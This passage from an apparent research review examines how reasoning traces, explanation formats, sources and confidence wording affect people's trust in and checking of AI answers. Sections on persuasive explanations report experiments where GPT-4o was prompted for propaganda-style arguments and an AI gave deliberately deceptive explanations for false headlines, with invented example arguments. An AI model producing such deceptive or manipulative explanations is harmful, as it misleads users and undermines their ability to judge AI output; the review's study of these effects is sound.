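The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the more reliable one because GPT-5 supplied both. Summaries raised trust and made the chatbot more interesting to use, but people did not solve more problems with them. The data, from nearly 190 people in each group, make it unlikely that summaries raised the average score by more than about a quarter of a problem. This result is much firmer than any from the science problems.

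Participants who saw full traces scored significantly lower than both other groups, and trusted the AI about as much as those who saw summaries. But the traces may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They selected problems on which both models did equally well, but the smaller one may still have written less clearly. This group also had to press a button to see the answer, whereas the others saw it automatically.

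The researchers argue that the button should have helped by letting people think for themselves before they saw the answer. But it could also have led some people to guess the AI's answer from a long and confusing trace. A study that showed the same model's traces in full to some people and in summary to others, with or without a button, would show which effect the button has.

Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot give some idea of what went wrong. About 35% of those with full traces said they mainly relied on it for answers, compared with about 28% of those with summaries. About 21% of those with full traces said they compared its reasoning with their own, as did about 29% of those with summaries. One in ten of those with full traces complained about the length or found them confusing, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". These differences are small and self-reported,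 so they are only weak evidence that full traces encouraged copying.

### Confidence that did not track performance

All three groups thought they had done much better than they had. The overestimate was largest with full traces (2.44 problems), because people scored lower but did not lower their estimates. With summaries it was 1.96, not significantly different from the 1.74 for answers alone.

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether people were more confident when they were right. They took one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person and calculated how often the correct one had the higher confidence rating. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect self-knowledge 100%. The averages were 58.6% with answers alone, 58.7% with summaries and 56.2% with full traces, and did not differ significantly. This measures how well people judged their own final answers, rather than how well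 they told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But if the reasoning had helped people notice the AI's mistakes, they should have become less confident in answers based on those mistakes.

Enjoyment predicted the overestimates better than trust did. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores by more, and trust had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for this. They suggest that people mistook a smooth, engaging conversation for a sign that they were doing well. This is plausible, but enjoyment and trust were closely related (a correlation of 0.65), and people rated both after finishing the test. Believing they had done well may have made people enjoy the chatbot more.

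People who reported planning, monitoring and evaluating their thinking while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). Self-reports are therefore a poor measure of whether users check an AI's reasoning carefully.

No group solved the problems without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot helped. The groups with traces or summaries answered three extra questions about the AI's reasoning after each problem, which may have affected how they approached the next one. The answer-only group finished in 43 minutes on average and the summary group in 59, but the summary group spent some of those 16 minutes answering the extra questions.

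### Planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 students to find mistakes in reasoning, which neither earlier experiment did. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the question. After looking for the errors, the students chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating an AI's output.

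The simplest format with visible reasoning was a plain series of steps. In others, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, broke the problem into smaller questions, or adapted a template from similar problems. In another format the model answered directly, and in the last it sampled five solutions and took the most common answer.

| Format | Chose it as most helpful | Noticed a planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution | Picked the right step |
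|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Five solutions | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

(Five students saw no difference between the formats. The figures for noticing and reporting errors include cases where students said they couldn't tell which step, if any, was wrong.)

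Lim and colleagues emphasise that the most popular formats were not the best for checking. The evidence is strongest for locating errors. Students who noticed an error almost always identified the right step when the solution was shown as plain steps, but often picked the wrong one when it began with a plan. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence for the rest of the mismatch between students' preferences and their performance is weaker. Students noticed at least 92% of the errors in every format, so their preferences made little difference to detection. The difference in false alarms between plans and plain steps was only five cases against two. The difference in popularity was also small, with 13 students choosing plans and 11 choosing plain steps. Smaller questions were equally popular, and students located errors in them nearly as well as in plain steps.

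The students also seem to have had some insight into what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain steps got the most votes, with 16. Smaller questions got the most votes for locating an error, with 13 to 10 for plain steps, and for evaluating a solution critically instead of accepting it. In the test, students located errors best with these two formats. Asking which format helps with a specific task may therefore be a better guide than asking which is most helpful overall.

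The researchers also tested the formats slightly differently. They planted errors in general-knowledge solutions only when the format used smaller questions or a template, because they could not add clean errors in the other formats. The poor result for templates could therefore partly reflect the different mix of exam problems.

### Why the planted errors were easier to catch

If noticing a planted error counts as a hit, the six formats have d′ values between 2.2 and 2.9. In the experiment with science problems, no condition reached 0.6. The students had a much easier task, so their higher values do not necessarily mean they were better judges of AI reasoning. Their problems included school arithmetic, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Students who could do each step themselves did not have to rely on how convincing it sounded.

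More importantly, each student saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. If a shop sold 40 apples in five solutions and 45 in the sixth, the sixth is probably wrong, and a student could notice this without following the reasoning. People using a chatbot usually see one solution, so the detection rates are likely higher than they would be in ordinary use. Giving each student a different problem in each format would have removed this clue.

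Even on easy problems, students showed little agreement about which step in a correct solution was most responsible for the answer. Agreement was low in every format, from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Plans and templates made changes of approach somewhat easier to see, but did not help students agree on the key step. Readers who don't know which step an answer depends on may check the wrong one.

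On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), the students averaged 2.64 for solutions that began with a plan and 1.84 for direct answers, so they were somewhat less inclined to check the planned solutions. This could be a problem if the plan makes an unsound solution look organised, but it could also be reasonable, since a direct answer gives a reader less to judge it by.

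### Reasoning rewritten for people to check

Reasoning traces are not written for readers, so a version designed for checking might work better. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B divide its solutions to school mathematics problems into self-contained steps, each stating its goal, the facts it used and its result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct it and have the model redo everything after that point.

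Eighty people each judged four solutions, two of them wrong. Thirty-seven saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | New format | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct judgments | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format easier to use and more useful, but they did not judge the solutions more accurately. The differences in accuracy and corrections favoured the ordinary format, though neither was significant. Schröppel tested only whether the new format scored higher, and the difference in usefulness would probably not have been significant in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction.

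The correction rates cover only people who caught at least one of the two wrong solutions. Just 13 of the 37 people with the new format did so, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary steps. This difference also falls a little short of significance, but it is in the wrong direction for a format meant to help people find mistakes. Schröppel suggests that the new solutions' length, about three times that of the ordinary ones, may have cancelled out the benefits. With only two wrong solutions per person, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

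Other redesigns have done better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that 125 people detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Interactive versions raised this to 80.6% for written steps, 82.5% for steps in the form of a computer program and 85.6% for a graph. Participants also preferred the graph, the format with the highest detection rate. These percentages alone don't show whether false alarms rose too.

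The effect of graphs may depend on the task. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, had GPT-5.4 lay out its reasoning as a graph of claims, with lines for support and objections. They made a text version from the same graph, so the two versions differed in presentation more than in content. In an experiment with 204 people, the graph made trust better calibrated on verbal reasoning problems, but people found it more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, people found the graph more engaging and helpful, but their trust was less well calibrated.

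In both cases, people preferred the version that led to worse calibration. This is a stronger example of the mismatch than the one among the 50 students, because it occurred in both directions with the same pair of formats. On the verbal problems, the graph's advantage was greatest for hard questions and for more analytical thinkers, who may have been more willing to put in the effort it required.

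## Persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions

A prediction about a person can be wrong even if its explanation contains no mistake, whereas a wrong answer to an exam problem usually has a mistake in its working. Suppose an AI predicts that a student will pass a course because she has missed only two classes. That reason may be true, relevant and exactly what the AI relied on, and she may still fail. With no error to find, a reader has to judge how strongly the reason supports the prediction. Two experiments tested how written explanations affect decisions about uncertain outcomes like this one. A third tested what happens when an AI argues for deliberately false verdicts.

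### Predicting incomes and exam results

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people one of two tasks. Half used census records to judge whether someone earned more than about $108,000 in today's money. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. For each case, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, chose an answer and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had been right. Everyone did six practice cases and 20 real ones.

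In each task, 40 people saw only the prediction, and three groups of 40 also saw an explanation by GPT-4o. For the first group, the researchers asked the model only to explain its prediction. For the second, they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the third, "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

One case involved a 17-year-old student who had never failed a class and had missed only two. GPT-4o predicted a pass every time. The neutral explanation listed these facts as "positive indicators", while the propaganda version called any doubt "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. In the income task, one explanation described a young executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty.

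Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. This is what they found, with both tasks combined:

| What people saw | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | People more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | Higher (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
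| Persuasive explanation | Perhaps higher (p < 0.09) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | Not clearly higher | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), and the explanations had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), although the kind of explanation accounted for only about 3% of its variation. The number of people who beat the AI did not differ significantly.

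The "neutral" explanations had a neutral tone but still supported the AI's prediction. In the one for the executive, GPT-4o noted that she worked only 28 hours a week, then suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for it. Since all three versions gave reasons to believe the prediction, having reasons at all may have mattered more than how strongly GPT-4o worded them.

The format could also explain the extra reliance. The explanations appeared word by word, and participants couldn't answer until the text was complete, whereas people who saw only the prediction could answer immediately. An empty explanation that appeared in the same way would have shown whether the content made any difference.

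Extreme wording did not raise reliance further. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people found it unconvincing, and they cite other research in which logical, unemotional messages persuaded people more than emotional ones. But they had asked GPT-4o to use fallacies, so the result is weak evidence about skilled persuasion. It also doesn't show that propaganda puts people off, because the study found a clear difference only between neutral explanations and none.

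People took longest to answer after reading the extreme versions. Timing started only when the full text was on the screen, so they may have been rereading it or deciding what to think of it.

### Why the unchanged accuracy is hard to interpret

GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67–69% of the time for the students and 72–76% for the incomes. Following such an AI more often should normally raise people's accuracy a little, but it had not. To find out why, the researchers compared how often people followed right and wrong predictions. People followed right predictions more often in every condition, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more.

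The researchers made this exploratory comparison after seeing the main results, and they present it as a chart without a significance test. It is a good reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't establish that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The accuracy result settles little, as a simple example shows. An AI that is right 70% of the time makes 70 right and 30 wrong predictions out of every 100. If explanations lead people to accept ten percentage points more of each, they accept seven more right predictions and three more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by four points. Accuracy would stay the same only if the seven extra right predictions were matched by seven extra wrong ones, a rise of 23 points in the share of wrong predictions accepted.

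If reliance rose about equally on right and wrong predictions, accuracy should have risen slightly, and the experiment could easily have missed it. With 80 people per condition and 20 decisions each, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about three percentage points either way. A five-point rise in reliance would raise accuracy by only two points. The result (p = 0.44) is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

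The study also does not show whether explanations helped people understand the AI. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and others in which people usually found LLM-written narratives more convincing than the technical explanations they were based on. People also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better with the narratives than with raw SHAP scores, which estimate how much each fact contributed to a prediction. But the narratives did not change how often people agreed with the AI.

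*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) suggests the opposite about understanding, though it used two LLMs in place of human readers. When it added a written explanation to SHAP scores and other metrics, the LLMs' accuracy at predicting a model's output fell from 41.7% to 39.2%, while their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92. The accuracy differences between conditions were not significant, and LLMs may not respond to explanations as people do.

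### Screening applications to MIT Solve

Participants in the income and exam tasks were judging strangers for a small payment. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested explanations on real applications to MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 72 experts connected with the platform and 156 people from the wider community screened 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round.

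The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

With AI, screeners were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationales made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts.

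This makes sense if rationales are most persuasive when readers are least able to check them. A screener can check an application for a missing fact but can't look up whether an idea is original. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. Doctors may be susceptible too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and laypeople which suggests that explanations might sometimes do more harm than good.

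*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions from the experiment to test whether the screeners made better decisions, which the evidence above does not show. The analysis used experts' in-depth evaluations of the entries to judge quality, according to a longer abstract reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology. Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it, and their decisions were better. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendations alone. The abstract gives no figure for the improvement in quality.

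A 2026 version of the research is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, rationales added no benefit. The versions seem to differ on whether screeners with rationales still did better than screeners with no AI. If they didn't, the rationales were not just unnecessary but cancelled out the benefit of the recommendations.

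Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the later version, reports that four experts provided the benchmark for correct decisions. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not its recommendations came with rationales, compared with a baseline of 54% when they couldn't see the recommendations. Because overall agreement was about the same with and without rationales, the extra compliance must have been mostly confined to certain recommendations.

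According to Okoone, AI rationales led screeners to let fewer weak entries through, but also to reject substantially more entries that the experts wanted to advance. Suppose rationales cause screeners to reject six more entries in every 100, three weak and three strong. The number of correct decisions stays the same. But a weak entry that gets through faces another round of judging, while a strong one that is rejected is out of the competition. A funder looking for unusual ideas could therefore be worse off even though accuracy is unchanged. A team screening for fraud might prefer the extra rejections.

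In this experiment, a decision counted as correct if it agreed with the expert panel. The panel could be wrong about which ideas will succeed, and it may be especially unreliable for unconventional ones. This weakens the evidence that rationales made MIT Solve lose good ideas, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two AI conditions, because both were compared with the same experts' judgments.

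The researchers argue that people accept a persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves, but their mouse-tracking data complicate this. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked on the recommendation more often were also more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. The rationale may have given them something specific to check. Screeners may also have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

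MIT Solve has since used an AI screening tool that relies less on prose. *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the tool estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff decide the "To Review" cases, so the tool shows them which applications to examine without first giving them an argument for either verdict.

### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

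In both of these experiments, the AI defended its own best guess. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) also tested explanations for verdicts that the researchers knew to be false. The 589 participants each saw either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements, some true and some false. They rated each one from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change their rating.

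Some participants saw only the AI's verdict (for example, that a headline was false), while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback. The deceptive feedback labelled true statements as false or false ones as true.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than false verdicts alone did. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation fairly well, because the verdict was wrong in both cases. Neither scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking nor trusting AI less reliably protected people.

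The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the honest ones. Part of the difference may come from how much room people had to change their ratings, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an LLM is better at arguing for falsehoods. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. Someone who already disbelieves a false headline also has little reason to change their mind when an honest AI agrees.

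Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they appeared to support the verdict but did not. Participants found these explanations less credible and were less easily deceived by them, though the paper describes the effect as diminished rather than eliminated.

The paper's introduction imagines a headline that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis, and an AI that defends it by pointing to freeze-drying. Here are two invented versions of that defence:

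- "Freeze-drying vaccines releases more greenhouse gas than all the world's power stations."
- "Vaccine makers use freeze-drying, an industrial process that needs special equipment."

The statement about power stations is false but would support the headline if it were true, while the statement about equipment is true but gives no reason to believe the headline. A careful reader can reject the equipment argument without knowing anything about vaccines, but needs some knowledge of emissions to reject the claim about power stations. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That should help with arguments like the one about equipment, but a deceiver can get around it by inventing evidence that would support the conclusion if it were true.

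This fits Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment on health statements, in which only the plausible explanations made much difference. Together, the two studies suggest that readers notice when a reason fails to support its conclusion but are much less protected against a reason that is untrue.

### Good-faith errors and deliberate deception

A reader may see little difference between a mistaken explanation and a deceptive one. If GPT-4o wrongly predicts that a student will pass and gives encouraging reasons, those reasons support a false conclusion, just as a deceptive explanation does. Ulysse Maes and colleagues call LLM explanations misleading when they are both inaccurate and persuasive, regardless of anyone's intentions. Danry and colleagues point out that misleading explanations can come from a model's errors as well as from people who want to spread falsehoods.

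How much harm an explanation can do still depends on whether the system is honest or deceptive. An honest system is wrong only by mistake, as GPT-4o was in roughly three cases in ten, while a deceptive one can give false answers selectively, on the questions that matter most.

Another difference is that participants in the income and exam tasks had a table of facts beside the explanation. GPT-4o could exaggerate the importance of a degree, but a reader would have noticed if it had invented one. Someone reading an explanation of a headline usually has no such table. This may be one reason why extreme wording had so little effect in the income and exam tasks while deceptive explanations of headlines were so effective.

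That can only be a guess, because the experiments used different questions, measures and instructions to the models. Marusich and colleagues left deceptive explanations for future work. A direct comparison would show people the same wrong verdicts, with reasons either from a model that had made the mistake itself or from a model told to mislead. Unlike some of the political messages in earlier research, none of the explanations in these three experiments was tailored to its reader, so the results also don't show whether personalising either kind would make it more effective.

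### When following the AI more often is reasonable

Following a mostly correct AI more often can be sensible even for a reader who can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Data from Marusich and colleagues give this argument some support. Of the 320 participants, 86 were more accurate than GPT-4o, so most could probably have done at least as well by accepting every prediction without reading anything.

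Adding human judgment to an AI's forecast can make it less accurate. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a test in which AI models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which of two Kickstarter projects would raise more money. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked nearly four in five pairs correctly, compared with about three in five for the best human forecasters. Combined human and AI forecasts were less accurate than the AI's alone. However, the test averaged predictions, and people who can see an AI's reasons may combine them with their own knowledge more selectively.

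The MIT Solve experiment only partly supports the argument. When screeners saw GPT-4's recommendations without rationales, they agreed with it more often and made better decisions, as the argument predicts. When they also saw rationales, they followed more of the rejections, but their decisions did not improve further by the expert panel's standard.

The income and exam results neither support nor refute the argument. Accuracy did not measurably rise with reliance, but the expected gain was too small for the experiment to detect. The argument doesn't apply to deceptive feedback, because it assumes that the AI is usually right.

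Even when relying more on an AI would make readers more accurate, an explanation is a poor way to increase their reliance. GPT-4o can write equally confident reasons whether it is right 70% or 40% of the time, and at 40% the extra reliance would make readers less accurate. Readers who knew how often the AI was right could decide how much to rely on it without being persuaded. Information about individual predictions may be even more useful. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a model was than when they saw only its prediction.

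Persuasive text can also help if it doesn't always support the AI's recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which LLM-written comments to show people who were predicting incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Each comment discussed how one fact about the person being judged affected the prediction. The algorithm's choices made people's decisions more accurate and their reliance on the AI more appropriate. The chosen comments supported the AI's recommendation more often when it matched the decision the algorithm was steering people toward. Because the algorithm steers people, the benefit depends on how well it identifies when the AI is likely to be wrong.

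## Factual answers with explanations, sources and contradictions

People can look up the answer to a factual question, such as how many South Americans live in Brazil, but not whether a particular student will pass a course. An AI's answer to a factual question can therefore include something to check, such as a link, a quoted passage or a pair of figures. Several experiments have tested whether people use this material and whether it protects them from accepting wrong answers better than an explanation does.

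### Explanations compared with a search engine

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. Some read an LLM's verdict with an explanation, and others read search results. Those with explanations worked significantly faster and were about as accurate as those with search results, but they relied on the LLM too much when its explanation was wrong.

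Similar overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an LLM is right about 80 of 100 claims. People who read its explanations might judge 72 of those 80 correctly and 6 of the other 20, while people who search might judge 62 and 16 correctly. Both groups judge 78 claims correctly, but most of the first group's mistakes are on claims the LLM also got wrong.

Si and colleagues then had the LLM argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. Showing people both arguments reduced over-reliance, but it was not significantly better than showing them the search results. Combining search results with an LLM explanation was no better than search results alone. Two opposing arguments are also less convenient than a single explanation, because readers have to decide which is stronger. With exam answers, people accepted fewer right answers when they saw explanations for both sides than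 when they saw one-sided explanations.

### Explanations and links for difficult questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the earlier study had only 16 people per condition. In their larger experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Everyone saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

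| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

(The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the paper's percentages.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, by 11.0 percentage points when it was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. In the researchers' regression, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Their bias (c) shifted clearly towards accepting answers, regardless of whether they were right.

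By contrast, sources shown without an explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0 points. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

The values of d′ are low, and two are negative, because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

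People's ratings are the clearest sign that they could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale for how well Theta had justified its answer, people rated explanations of right answers 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65.3% of people wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did.

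Whether sources or explanations work better depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta's 50% accuracy, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% correctly with sources and 72.1% with explanations. If all mistakes are equally serious, the two formats work equally well when the AI is right about 75% of the time.

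### Who clicked on the links

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Those who did were more discerning:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |
| Had sources but did not click | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |

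People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. More careful people probably click more often and would have caught more errors anyway. People who clicked also took longer, averaging 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 for people who had sources but didn't click.

People still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers after clicking links to pages that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look better supported than it is.

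In a smaller study, the same researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Participants in this study looked at sources in 63.8% of cases, perhaps because someone was watching.

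### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included Theta's claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half.

People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). Without any explanation, they accepted about 73%. Contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the extra reliance that explanations had created, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

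The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. For example, people might have known more about Brazil. A better test would use two versions of the same explanation, one with the contradiction and one without.

In all three cases, the contradictory explanation included the fact needed to find the right answer. For example, one said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A contradiction that revealed an error without revealing the answer might help less, particularly if a question had more than two options.

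### What models know and what readers think they know

The probabilities an LLM assigns to possible answers often give some indication of whether its answer is right, but readers usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. Participants read a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Each person did this for 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia.

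The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's probabilities in two ways. The first uses calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|.

Suppose Anna is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 36 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in each of 40 answers, of which 20 (50%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

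The second measure, which Fernandes and colleagues used for logic problems, is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Statisticians call this the AUC, for "area under the curve", and guessing gives 0.5. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's AUC and people's. A person can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If half of an AI's answers are right and Anna is 50% confident in all of them, her calibration error is 0 and her AUC is 0.5.

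| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

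People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, in which the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied this wording regardless of how confident the model was. They then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability.

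This narrowed both gaps. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap fell from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. With GPT-4o mini, people ended up better calibrated than the model.

The result comes from a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. This inflates the figures somewhat, but the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649, against 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

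People seem to have responded more to the stated confidence than to the reasons. Some of those reasons were poor, because the model had to give reasons for doubt regardless of its actual confidence. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Matched wording can therefore improve people's confidence judgments even when the explanation is unsound.

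This did not improve participants' own answers. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they chose one themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people little if they don't know a better one, although outside an experiment they could look it up.

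Matched wording is also limited by how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that this separation usually has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual answers. At that level, a model that withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers. An assistant that said "I'm not sure" about most of its wrong answers would therefore also say it about many right ones.

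### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

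A small workshop study suggests that medium-length explanations might be best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a critical-thinking test, with answers and reasoning by GPT-5. Eight of the answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning as it was. The table shows the model-estimated rates for the shortest, middle and longest third of the texts:

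| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17–49% |

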